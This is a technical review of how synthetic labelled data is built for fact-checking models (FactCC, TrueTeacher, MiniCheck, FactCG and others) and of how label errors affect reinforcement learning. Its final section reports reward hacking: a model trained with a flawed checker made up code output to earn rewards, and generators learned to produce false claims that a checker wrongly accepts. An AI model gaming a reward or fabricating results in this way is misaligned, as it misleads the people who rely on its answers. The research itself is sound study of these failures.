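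Two of the three examples that Ju and colleagues print are from TriviaQA, and both have problems. In a passage about the actor David Soul, the program replaced Chicago with Amritsar. The passage now says he was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the Amritsar White Sox. The label is still correct because the passage supports the answer "Amritsar", but the text is absurd.

The other example may have a wrong label. The question is which island group uses the rufiyaa as its currency. The recorded answer is Sri Lanka, but the printed snippet of the altered passage reads "The rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives". This could be a misprint. According to the paper, a software agent carried out the whole research pipeline, including the draft, and it may have copied the sentence from the original passage.

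However, the algorithm allows such an error. If the program matches the answer "Maldives" to a longer name, such as "Republic of Maldives", it replaces only the longer name and leaves "the Maldives" unchanged wherever it appears alone. The audit would still pass the example because it searches only for the matched name, not the old answer. Searching the altered passage for the old answer as well would catch these cases with almost no extra work.

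Partial matches can also cause errors when the recogniser picks out only part of the answer, such as "Paris" in "the Treaty of Paris". The passage then mentions the Treaty of Amritsar, but the recorded answer to a question about a treaty is a city. The program also doesn't follow indirect references, so after it changes Chicago to Amritsar, a later sentence may still call it "the Windy City". Ju and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that their audit showed no effect from it, but none of the four checks could have detected one.

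Longpre and colleagues instead had annotators read an altered passage and highlight the words that answered the question. For swaps within a type, the annotators agreed with the label 82% of the time, compared with 91% for unaltered passages. Each figure comes from 80 to 100 examples, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 20 points. Some disagreement is also harmless. In one altered passage, Abby graduated from Canberra and took a master's degree at Georgia State. The label for where she went to college is "Canberra", but "Georgia State" is also a reasonable answer.

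Edited claims fail differently, because an edit can leave the claim true. If an article reports that two ministers resigned, a claim that one of them did is still supported after the other's name is swapped in. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) picked a random article, about a fire truck that sank into a waterlogged sinkhole in Los Angeles, and looked at what several methods had done with it.

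DocNLI replaces words in human-written summaries. It changed "morning" to "night", which is an error, but its three other edits introduced no errors. One of them changed "flooding call" to "emergency call", which is still accurate. Falsesum uses a trained model to fill in phrases that a program has removed. Its output described a truck as "nearly swallowed by water", which the article supports well enough. FactCC changed "fire truck" to "fire engine". Gekhman and colleagues count this as a successfully introduced error, though many readers would use both terms for the same vehicle.

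Gekhman and colleagues used an earlier human evaluation of Falsesum to estimate how common such failures are. They estimate that 83.5% of its labels are right and about one in six is wrong, so a label that Falsesum assigns by construction is likely, but not guaranteed, to be correct.

### Clues left by the edit

Even with a correct label, an edited text can train a checker to detect odd phrases rather than factual inconsistency. "Charlton coach Bordeaux" looks odd on its own, so a checker can learn to reject this claim without reading the article. It will then miss a well-written falsehood.

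The FactCC procedure guards against some of these shortcuts. Stilted wording from the translation step appears in both supported and unsupported claims, because the program also inserts errors into the paraphrases. It adds noise regardless of the label. But a checker could do fairly well by looking for an exact copy of the claim in the article, since untouched sentences appear there word for word and edited ones usually don't. This shortcut would be useless on XSum, where summaries reword nearly everything. It may have contributed to FactCC's poor result there, although the lack of multi-sentence paraphrases could also explain that result.

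Altered passages also contain clues, such as ungrammatical substitutes. Annotators for Longpre and colleagues judged the substitute grammatical in 84% of swaps within a type and 16% of swaps across types. The figure was 98% both for unaltered passages and for substitutes drawn from Wikidata by popularity, which suggests that choosing replacements carefully removes much of the problem.

A generator may treat implausible passages differently from plausible ones. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name, their model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. Ignoring an implausible passage is often sensible. But if a developer trains a generator on passages like the one about Amritsar, Illinois, it might learn to follow passages that look doctored and go on ignoring ordinary ones. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question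 Answering Systems* cites earlier work in which models accepted a conflicting passage more readily when it was coherent. A developer can get a coherent passage by having a language model write it from scratch.

*Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) controls the style of its false examples. Its prompt gives a language model a good reply, a description of one kind of error with an example, and a set of style guidelines. The model then writes a false reply with that error in that style, and the error takes priority if the two conflict. If false and genuine replies share a style, a checker can't use style to tell them apart.

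A developer can measure the clues by training a checker on the claims without their sources. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the wording or from parametric knowledge. Neither Kryściński and colleagues nor Gekhman and colleagues report such a test, so readers can only guess how large the problem is in their data.

### Artificial errors and real ones

Rules produce only the errors their writers thought of, and models may make others. Zhang and colleagues compared such planned errors with those of a chatbot that answers from a given set of facts. In 54% of its hallucinations, the chatbot added an attribute to something already under discussion, and in 5% it introduced a new name. New names made up 67.5% of the errors in FADE, a data set that swaps names in human-written replies, and 37% in HaluEval, where a language model wrote errors of types chosen in advance. Training a checker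 on either data set would give it far too many examples of new names and, at least with FADE, far too few of invented attributes.

Rules derived from the mistakes of 2020 models are also unlikely to describe those of current models. Zhang and colleagues ran one GPT-3.5-based detector on collections of model output from different years. Its F1 score fell from 0.78 on text from systems of around 2020 to 0.13 on a collection from late 2023 that included GPT-4. The collections differ in other ways, so improvements in the models that wrote the text probably explain only part of the drop.

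Gekhman and colleagues tested how much this matters for the finished checker. They took 100,000 training examples from each of five methods, all based on CNN and Daily Mail articles and with equal numbers of both labels. They combined each set with ANLI, a human-written NLI collection, and trained an 11-billion-parameter model on each mixture. Then they tested the checkers on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and on summaries of XSum articles, which none of the training sets contained.

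The scores in the table are ROC-AUC percentages, where ROC-AUC is the probability that the checker scores a randomly chosen supported summary higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random guessing scores 50.

| Data added to ANLI | How the false claims arise | Familiar documents | Unfamiliar documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactCC | Rules edit article sentences | 84.2 | 81.3 |
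| DocNLI | Word and name swaps in human summaries | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| FactEdit | A model refills phrases in human summaries | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| Falsesum | A model refills phrases in human summaries | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| TrueTeacher | Summarisation models make their own mistakes | 87.9 | 86.0 |

On familiar documents, most of the edited data helped and Falsesum did as well as any alternative, so a developer who tested only on these would have chosen it with confidence. On unfamiliar documents, all four editing methods made the checker worse than adding no data, and Falsesum lowered its score by almost ten points.

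The comparison probably favours TrueTeacher slightly. Its articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail, but Gekhman and colleagues had trained the models that summarised them on XSum. The checker had therefore been trained on summaries in the same terse style as those in the second test, though the documents were new to it. This might explain part of TrueTeacher's lead on unfamiliar documents, but not why the edited data did harm.

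### Labelling what models really write

For TrueTeacher, Gekhman and colleagues collected summaries that models had written and labelled them afterwards, rather than choosing a label first and making a text to fit. They used five summarisation models of different sizes to get a variety of errors, and collected about 1.4 million summaries. FLAN-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, then labelled each summary as supported or unsupported by its article. It labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries unsupported, compared with 14% of the largest model's.

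Adding the full data set to ANLI raised the checker's average ROC-AUC on the summarisation part of *TRUE* from 82.7 to 87.8. FLAN-PaLM, the much larger model that had labelled the added data, scored 84.9. Gekhman and colleagues attribute the checker's higher score to specialisation, since it was trained on only one task, with a great many examples.

The way these labels are made no longer guarantees that they are correct. Specialists checked 100 of them and agreed with 89, including 49 of the 50 "unsupported" labels but only 40 of the 50 "supported" ones, so the judge's usual mistake was to label a text "supported" when it contained an error.

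Two further experiments help to separate the benefit of realistic text from that of better labels. When FLAN-PaLM relabelled the Falsesum examples, the average score on *TRUE* rose from 80.8 to 85.3. When Gekhman and colleagues kept the model-written summaries but flipped enough labels at random to match Falsesum's estimated error rate, the score was 85.5. With both model-written summaries and FLAN-PaLM's labels, it was 86.4. Either change alone thus brings most of the gain, so anyone who already has a large set of edited claims can get much of the benefit by having a strong model relabel it. Random flips do less harm than Falsesum's real labelling errors, though, because failed edits follow patterns that a checker can learn.

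A developer without access to a very large judge model can combine several weaker ones. *WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses three existing checkers to score real model outputs. Confident scores count as votes for or against the claim, and uncertain ones count as abstentions. A statistical model then estimates how often each checker votes and how often it is right, using the pattern of agreement among the checkers and no human labels.

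If checker i votes with probability β_i and is right with probability α_i when it votes, the probability of its output given the true label is β_i α_i for a correct vote, β_i (1 − α_i) for a wrong one and 1 − β_i for an abstention. Multiplying these over all the checkers gives one product for "supported" and another for "unsupported". The first product divided by the sum of both is the probability that the claim is supported. Suppose two checkers with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 vote for a claim and one with 0.6 votes against. The β terms cancel, and the result is

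(0.8 · 0.7 · 0.4) / (0.8 · 0.7 · 0.4 + 0.2 · 0.3 · 0.6) ≈ 0.86.

The new checker trains on this number instead of a yes or no. With 435 million parameters, it averaged 84.8 on nine *TRUE* data sets, against 81.5 for the 11-billion-parameter model trained on ANLI and 66.7 for FactCC. Only part of this score came from the voting, because Wu and colleagues had first trained their model on human-labelled NLI data, which alone brought it to 80.3. A simple majority vote in place of the statistical model would have reached 83.8. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the checkers err independently. If all three miss the same kind of error, the method will label claims containing it "supported" with high confidence.

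Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite real chatbot replies into faithful and hallucinated versions, a method that falls between editing and labelling. They gave GPT-4 no list of error types, and its errors were closer to the chatbot's own; 53% were added attributes and 16% were new names. A small checker trained on the rewrites reached an F1 of 0.76 on 312 of the chatbot's replies, compared with 0.70 when trained on HaluEval and 0.63 when trained on FADE.

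The main weakness is that the supposedly faithful versions are wrong about half the time. In the sample that people checked, GPT-4 repaired only 11 of 59 hallucinated replies. Yet F1 dropped to 0.68 when Zhang and colleagues instead used the chatbot's original replies as the "supported" examples, although those were faithful almost as often. Part of the reason may be that when GPT-4 has rewritten only the false examples, a checker can learn to recognise its phrasing instead of the errors. When GPT-4 has rewritten the examples for both labels, that phrasing appears in both.

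## Labels made by writing a source from scratch

A developer who writes the source can decide how hard the supporting evidence is to find. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) wanted examples that train two skills they found weak in existing checkers. The first is checking every fact in a sentence, since a language model's sentences often contain several. The second is combining the evidence for a single fact when it lies in two different sentences of the source.

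One example is a summary of a television interview. According to the summary, some airlines say weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the transcript, the expert accepts the excuse about the weather and rejects only the one about labour. A checker therefore has to check "disagree" against both excuses, because the transcript supports it only for labour.

### From a claim to a document

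The first of the two methods in *MiniCheck* starts from about 400 sentences in Wikipedia and turns each into a set of labelled examples:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it together but not separately. If the fact is that about 1,000 fans fainted at a concert, one sentence can give the attendance as 20,000 and the other can say that 5% of the audience fainted.
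3. GPT-4 writes a one-paragraph news article that includes all these sentences. The prompt forbids it to state conclusions, because an article that mentioned the 1,000 fans would save the checker the arithmetic. The claim and this article get the label "supported".
4. GPT-4 writes another article from the same list with one sentence left out. This article should no longer support the fact, so the claim gets the label "unsupported".
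5. GPT-3.5 merges the facts in every possible combination to make shorter claims. A shorter claim is "unsupported" only if it includes the fact that lost a sentence.

A claim with *l* facts yields one full article, up to 2*l* reduced ones and 2^*l* − 1 different claims. That makes up to (2*l* + 1)(2^*l* − 1) labelled pairs, or 15 for two facts and 49 for three.

One of the Wikipedia sentences states two facts, that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium and that the stadium has a capacity of 3,000. The full article covers the first by saying that more than 5,000 people in the caravan crossed into Mexico and that they have set up camp in the stadium. It covers the second by saying that the stadium used to hold 1,500 and that a renovation doubled this. Tang and colleagues print four of the five possible articles, which give twelve labelled pairs.

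| What the article leaves out | "Over 5,000 were staying there" | "It holds 3,000" | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| That the renovation doubled the capacity | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| That the stadium used to hold 1,500 | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| That the caravan had over 5,000 members | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

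Every claim in the table appears with both labels, so a checker can't learn the label from the claim's wording alone. It can't learn the label from GPT-4's style either, because GPT-4 wrote all four articles. Edited claims like those in FactCC lack both safeguards. GPT-4 probably invented the renovation, since the Wikipedia sentence mentions only the final capacity, but a consistency label doesn't depend on whether the renovation took place.

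### From a document to a claim

The second method starts from about 300 real news articles of roughly 500 words each, because articles that GPT-4 writes from a list of facts are not quite like real ones. A program cuts each article into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in a sentence of at most 15 words. Tang and colleagues assume that each chunk supports its summary, because language models rarely make mistakes when they summarise such short texts.

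GPT-3.5 then splits the summary sentence into facts, and a program deletes one sentence of the chunk at a time. After each deletion, GPT-4 checks whether the remaining text still supports each fact. A claim is "supported" if all of its facts pass and "unsupported" otherwise. GPT-4 also checks the facts against the other two chunks, which may report the same news in different words.

In this method, the developer has a claim written and pairs it with a real text from which a part has been deleted. The deletion doesn't determine the label, so the label is GPT-4's judgement, which can be too lenient. In one printed example, the claim is that delays have dashed hopes for the 2024 box office, "costing potentially $500 million". The source chunk mentions losses of about $400 million and $100 million, but they reduce the total for 2023. The claim reads as if the losses fell in 2024, yet the pair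 is labelled "supported".

Each method produced about 7,000 training examples. The share labelled "unsupported" was 42% for the first method and 65% for the second.

### Whether the label survives the missing sentence

The article may still support the fact when one sentence of the pair is left out. The other sentence may be enough on its own, another part of the article may imply the fact, or GPT-4 may add the fact while writing.

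Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to filter the examples at three points in the first method. It checked whether each pair of sentences together supported its fact, and 6% of the final pairs failed. It checked whether the full article mentioned every planned sentence, and 5% of the final articles failed. It also checked whether the fact lost its support when a sentence was left out of the article. In 53% of cases GPT-4 judged that the fact was still supported, so the "unsupported" label would have been wrong, and Tang and colleagues discarded these articles.

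The third check leaves a gap, at least as *MiniCheck* describes it. GPT-4 reads only the remaining sentence of the pair and the other atomic facts, not the reduced article, because it makes fewer mistakes on a short text. The check catches a fact that still follows from those inputs, but it misses one that GPT-4 added to the article and can miss details that support the fact in sentences written for another fact. The only safeguard against such additions is the instruction not to state conclusions, which Tang and colleagues say GPT-4 follows well.

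They also checked 40 pairs from each method by hand. Three of them labelled every pair without seeing the automatic label and then settled their disagreements. The automatic labels were right for 80% of the pairs from the first method and 78% from the second. With only 40 pairs, the true accuracy behind the 80% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. Single annotators matched the settled labels 85% and 88% of the time, so some of the pairs were hard for people too. One claim, for example, is that a woman married in the village of Spean Bridge, while the article says only that the couple lived there after the wedding.

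These labels are therefore no more accurate than Falsesum's, at an estimated 83.5%. Their errors may do less harm, though, because many of the disagreements concern borderline cases, whereas a failed edit like Falsesum's labels a claim "unsupported" when the source plainly supports it.

### MiniCheck against GPT-4

To test their checkers, Tang and colleagues combined ten human-labelled data sets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. It covers summaries, answers from search engines and other text, nearly all of it written by language models. They left out data sets such as HaluEval, in which a model had been instructed to make errors. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. A checker that accepts every claim scores 50%.

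Their best model has 770 million parameters. They trained it on the 14,000 written examples and 21,000 examples from ANLI, which also served as the base for TrueTeacher.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of checking the 13,000 test claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | $165 |
| AlignScore, the best earlier small checker | 70.4 | $0.20 |
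| MiniCheck without the written examples | 59.9 | $0.24 |

MiniCheck came close to GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost, which makes it cheap enough to score a generator's answers during training. It did not need the step in *FActScore* that splits claims into atomic facts. Splitting claims lowered MiniCheck's score to 73.3 and requires two to four times as many checks.

The last row overstates how much the checker learned from the written examples. A checker outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a claim counts as supported. The table uses 0.5 throughout. When Tang and colleagues instead chose the best threshold for each data set, the model without written examples rose to 69.1 and MiniCheck only to 75.1. Badly placed thresholds therefore accounted for about nine points of the almost 15-point gap. The remaining six are a better estimate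 of how much the examples improved the checker's ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones.

The two methods complement each other. Removing the first lowered the score at the standard threshold by 2.0 points, and removing the second lowered it by 3.2. Further training on the written examples also improved AlignScore, which had already been trained on 4.7 million examples, from 70.4 to 72.7.

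Tang and colleagues also tried a shortcut in which GPT-4 writes a supporting document in one step, then changes it so that it no longer supports the whole claim. In a similar shortcut for the second method, GPT-4 inserts an error into a summary sentence. Checkers trained on these simpler examples did poorly on unseen examples from the full methods, and one did worse than chance. The test favours the full methods because its labels come from the same procedure, but the result suggests that asking GPT-4 for difficult examples is a poor substitute for planning where the evidence goes.

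These results are from 2024. By January 2025 the benchmark had an eleventh data set, on which MiniCheck also did well. MiniCheck's overall average was then 75.0, compared with 75.9 for the newer GPT-4o. MiniCheck's rank later fell when other researchers corrected some of the benchmark's labels.

### Labels from a graph

MiniCheck's labels depend on GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, so a checker trained on them could learn GPT-4's mistakes. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to avoid this in *FactCG*, and they also thought MiniCheck's claims were too easy. They had GPT-4o count the hops in each supported claim, meaning the links between entities that a checker has to follow. Of the claims from MiniCheck's second method, 71% needed only one hop, compared with 43% in real summaries by language models and 51% in their answers to questions.

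Their procedure turns a document into a graph and takes the label from the graph:

1. GPT-4o extracts triples from the document, each with a short description as its relation.
2. A program picks a chain of three or four connected triples.
3. GPT-4o writes a short claim that mentions every entity in the chain. The claim and the original document get the label "supported".
4. The program picks one triple at random, and GPT-4o rewrites the document with as few changes as possible so that this relation is gone. The claim and the new document get the label "unsupported".

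In their prompt's example, the relation to remove is between India and its area. The rewritten passage no longer calls India the seventh-largest country but still describes its population and government.

Lei and colleagues made 2,068 examples in this way from the news articles that MiniCheck had used. They made another 14,646 from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two collections of questions that require several steps of reasoning. GPT-4o turned each question and its answer into a statement. MuSiQue includes questions that its passages can't answer, which supplied ready-made "unsupported" examples. From HotpotQA, Lei and colleagues kept only the examples that an existing NLI model got wrong. This favors hard examples, but it probably also favors mislabeled ones, just as wrong Wikidata entries were more common among Li's hardest questions.

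Although no language model is asked for the label, the label is right only if GPT-4o has done three other jobs properly, and Lei and colleagues report no check of the results. The extracted relation has to be in the document. The claim has to depend on the relation that GPT-4o later removes, although the prompt requires only a sentence that includes the entities. And the rewritten document must not imply the relation somewhere else. MiniCheck's filter found remaining support in 53% of its reduced articles. That figure doesn't carry over directly, because GPT-4o is told here to remove the relation wherever it occurs, but it is a reason to doubt unchecked deletions.

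The finished checker, also called FactCG, was trained partly on judged labels too. Lei and colleagues combined their examples with MiniCheck's training data, some of which GPT-4 had labelled. They trained three small models on the mixture and compared each with a MiniCheck version of the same model.

| Small model | MiniCheck, threshold 0.5 | FactCG, threshold 0.5 | MiniCheck, tuned thresholds | FactCG, tuned thresholds |
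|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 73.5 | 73.4 | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| DeBERTa | 73.1 | 75.6 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Flan-T5 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 76.7 |

Lei and colleagues emphasise that FactCG outperforms GPT-4o, which wrote FactCG's training examples. The DeBERTa version scored 77.2 against GPT-4o's 75.9 when they tuned its threshold separately for each of the eleven data sets. At the standard threshold it scored 75.6, slightly below GPT-4o's unchanged 75.9, and only one of the three small models gained anything over MiniCheck. A developer who has labelled examples from her own application can tune the threshold and may well see the larger gain, but she should expect little improvement without them.

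Lei and colleagues also tested whether the checkers combine sentences. They took claims that need at least two sentences of evidence and removed enough of those sentences that no complete set of evidence remained. The DeBERTa version of FactCG then rejected only 45% of the claims it had accepted with the full document, compared with 38% for MiniCheck. The extra examples helped, but FactCG still accepted more than half of the claims despite being trained for this skill. Some of these acceptances may be correct, since the test also assumes that removing evidence removes the support.

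### Written claims about real documents

MiniCheck and FactCG train on short texts, but many sources run to dozens of pages. For long documents, it is easier to keep the source and write the claims. *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) used government reports, scientific articles, meeting transcripts and stories. GPT-4o condensed each document to at most 1,000 words and wrote supported claims from this summary. It then made unverifiable versions by adding a plausible detail that the document doesn't mention, and contradictory versions by negating the claim, swapping an entity or reversing cause and effect.

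Three annotators checked 540 claims and agreed with 97% of the "supported" labels, 98% of the unverifiable ones and 99% of the contradictory ones. These rates are far higher than the 78–80% for MiniCheck, but the two checks differ. Elaraby and Maheswari's annotators judged whether an assigned label was right, which makes agreement easier than labelling blind. The claims were also the simplest of the three kinds in the study, and came from documents cut to about 4,000 tokens (about 3,000 words).

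When GPT-4o judged the same kind of simple claim, its agreement with the labels ranged from 72% to 100%, depending on the documents and the type of error. Agreement was lowest for claims that reversed a cause or argument in documents of up to 16,000 tokens. Either GPT-4o judges such claims poorly or some labels for longer documents are wrong, and the human check doesn't show which.

Elaraby and Maheswari then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 4,000 written examples at a time. They compared claims written directly from the summary, claims based on a graph of entities (as in FactCG), and claims based on a graph of arguments, which links a conclusion to the statements for and against it. They tested the models on new claims made by their own procedure, on human-labelled summary sentences (UniSummEval) and on claims about long financial reports (FinDVer). The table gives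 F1 scores.

| Model and training data | Own written claims | UniSummEval | FinDVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no extra training | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Llama, human-written ANLI | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Llama, mixture of written claims | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama, ANLI and written claims | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, no extra training | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen, written claims of one kind | 0.79–0.82 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.60–0.62 |

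Llama improved on the written claims and the financial reports but got slightly worse on real summaries. Its best score on the financial reports only matched Qwen's score before training. Qwen improved on the summaries but got worse on the other two tests, including the one that most resembled its training data. Training on near-perfect labels therefore did not reliably improve the models. A model that already checks claims reasonably well may learn little from 4,000 correct but fairly easy examples.

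The models' explanations for their verdicts improved more consistently, at least for Llama. GPT-4o judged them by choosing the "more detailed and supportive" of two explanations, which favours long ones. In a printed example, Llama's explanation after training on argument graphs is a long paragraph about a shipping company and includes an irrelevant takeover offer of $6.25 per share. It is unclear whether such explanations would help a person check the verdict.

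### A table of sentences and facts

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Health Fact-Checking with LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, found a way to get many labels from few judgements. GPT-4 summarises a document and splits the summary into atomic facts. A language model then fills in a table T with a row for each sentence s of the document and a column for each fact f, where T(s, f) = 1 if the sentence supports the fact and 0 otherwise. A program picks a random set S of sentences as the new source and one fact as the claim. The label is

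y = max T(s, f) over all s in S,

so the claim is "true" if at least one chosen sentence supports it. Once the table exists, the program can produce any number of examples without calling the language model again.

The formula treats each sentence separately. A fact that follows only from two sentences together gets a 0 in both rows and the label "false", even if both sentences are in the source. In MiniCheck's concert example, the label would be wrong whenever S contained both the attendance and the percentage. When Zhang, Qian and colleagues used their finished checker to check 500 summaries for hallucinations, it flagged two facts. One was a real hallucination, and the other was correct but followed only from several sentences together.

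They trained a small model on two collections of health and science claims, with and without the new examples. They tried ten settings for the share of sentences in S, from 10% to 100%. The best setting raised F1 from 0.812 to 0.831 on PubHealth and from 0.741 to 0.792 on SciFact. They chose the best setting using the same data they report results on, which makes a lucky result more likely. On PubHealth, between three and six of the ten settings beat the baseline, depending on the amount of training data.

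The gain on SciFact probably does not reflect better checking. Of the 338 test claims, 216 are true, so a program that always answers "true" has a precision of 0.64, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.780. The best model had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.98, so it answered "true" almost every time. It did this because nearly all of its added examples were labelled "true", since with 100% of the sentences in S, every fact that any sentence supports gets that label. The "false" claims in this version of SciFact also contradict their source, whereas the "false" claims from the table are only absent from theirs, so the model got no new practice at recognising contradictions.

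### Judged labels and constructed labels

A checker can outscore the judge whose labels it learned from, as TrueTeacher's did with FLAN-PaLM. This weakens the argument for graph-derived labels, which is that a checker can't become better than its judge. The main danger, as with Falsesum's failed edits, is mistakes that follow a pattern. If GPT-4 regularly misses a wrong year in a claim about money, as it did with the box office, a checker trained on its labels will probably miss it too.

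A developer can also give the judge an easier task than the checker's. Tang and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one fact and a few sentences at a time, then combined the answers into labels for whole claims and articles. These labels can be better than GPT-4's verdict on the whole claim. The advantage shrinks as documents get longer, and the labels become more expensive because the second method needs a new round of judgements for every deleted sentence. FactCG needs one call to extract the graph and two more for each pair of examples, however long the document is.

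Using a graph removes the need for a judge, but the labels then depend on the writer producing text that fits them. If the writer makes a mistake, the checker learns from a mislabeled example, just as it would if a judge had chosen the wrong label. People have measured the errors in MiniCheck's labels, though only on 80 pairs. Nobody has reported doing so for FactCG's. Lei and colleagues could have trained one checker on judged labels and another on graph labels from the same news articles, but they combined the two. Their results therefore show that more varied examples can help, but not whether removing the judge contributed.

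The two approaches work better together. A developer can build the example from a graph, so that she knows which relation carries the claim, and then have a different model from the one that wrote the source check whether that relation is gone from the text. The second model would reject some good examples by mistake, but judging by the 53% that MiniCheck's filter rejected, it would remove many more bad ones.

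## How label errors reach the trained model

A label can be wrong in two ways. Let a be the share of false claims labelled "supported", and b the share of true claims labelled "unsupported". An actor missing from a film's cast list in Wikidata adds to b. An outdated entry for a company's headquarters can add to both, because a claim naming the old city is labelled "supported" and a claim naming the new one is labelled "unsupported".

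"True" here means true of the world, which is usually what a developer who wants fewer hallucinations wants to reward. Under this definition, a consistency label can be wrong even if the checker made no mistake. For example, GopherCite's claim that Red Bull gives you wings was supported by its source but false, so it counts towards *a*. A developer who only wants answers that follow the source can read "true" as "supported by the source" without changing the formulas below.

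### The size of the reward signal

Suppose the generator gets a reward of 1 for a claim labelled "supported" and 0 for any other. A true claim gets the right label with probability 1 − b, so this is its expected reward. A false claim earns a on average. The expected difference between them is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

With perfect labels the difference is 1. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.20 it is 0.70, so training still favours true claims, but the signal is weaker. If a + b = 1, as when a coin toss decides each label, the reward carries no information about whether a claim is true. If a + b is greater than 1, false claims receive more reward on average than true ones.

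Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same result in the form a + (1 − a − b) · t, where t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The constant a drops out in GRPO because it raises each answer's reward and the group's average by the same amount. The derivation assumes that a and b are the same for every prompt and answer, and that the mislabelled true claims share nothing that sets them apart from other true claims, and likewise for false claims.

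Under these assumptions, a developer who knows both rates can correct for the errors on average by replacing each reward r with (r − a) / (1 − a − b). In the example, a "supported" label then gives a reward of about 1.29 and an "unsupported" label about −0.14. The average reward is exactly 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones. GRPO's rescaling would cancel this adjustment, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected reward in place of the advantage.

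Another version requires only b, which is estimated by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that a simple rule rejected. In mathematics training with real checkers, this version raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 31.6 to 33.7.

### Filtering and preference pairs

Suppose a generator writes 80 true claims and 20 false ones, and the error rates are again a = 0.10 and b = 0.20.

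| Label | True claims | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 64 | 2 | 66 |
| Unsupported | 16 | 18 | 34 |

If a developer fine-tunes only on the claims labelled "supported", 97% of her training claims are true instead of 80%. She loses 16 true claims, which matters little if she can generate more.

Discarding every answer that contains an "unsupported" claim strongly favours short answers. If each true claim independently has a 20% chance of being wrongly labelled "unsupported", an answer with two true claims survives with probability 0.8², or 64%, and one with ten survives with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. A generator trained on the remaining answers may learn to make fewer claims.

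Preference pairs also use the rejected claims, and 16 of the 34 are true. If the developer pairs a random "supported" claim with a random "unsupported" one, only 51% of the pairs rank a true claim above a false one. In 46% both claims are true, in 1.6% both are false, and in 1.4% the false claim ranks higher. If the errors are random, pairs of two true claims mostly waste computation, because each claim is as likely to be ranked higher as lower. If the checker tends to reject true claims about obscure people, these pairs train the generator to prefer claims about famous people.

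As the generator improves, a larger share of the "unsupported" labels are wrong. If 95 of the 100 claims are true and the checker has the same error rates, about four in five "unsupported" labels are wrong. The 1 − a − b formula doesn't show this because it compares the average true claim with the average false one, regardless of how many there are of each. A developer who builds preference pairs from a strong model's answers should have the "unsupported" claims checked a second time before paying for any other improvement.

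### Random errors and repeated ones

Training can succeed despite many random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions had been flipped. With correct rewards, it reached 76%. But another model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that rate.

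The two kinds of error also don't harm the trained model equally. In a programming experiment with 1 − a − b = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. Suppose that two of the 20 false claims in the example confuse a person with a namesake, and that the checker accepts every such claim because it retrieves the namesake's page, as happened in Dixit and Pandey's system. If the checker rejects the other 18, a is still 0.10 overall. But for namesake claims a is 1, so the difference in reward is 1 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.2, which means that these false claims receive a higher reward than true ones.

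When a developer filters a fixed set of answers, the number of bad claims that get through stays at two. In reinforcement learning, the generator learns to produce more namesake claims because they earn rewards, so the checker's average error rate rises during training even though the checker hasn't changed.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers to test how they affected training. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker accepted any answer with the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% for correct rewards. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

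The difference comes from what the model does when it uses the word. An answer that starts with "Certainly" can still contain a correct calculation. With "python", the model wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the trigger. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start, and usually faded if they were rare.

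The error rate before training predicted the damage poorly. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then limited the accepted errors to one side of the right answer, which halved the range of wrong answers that could earn a reward. The result was worse, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

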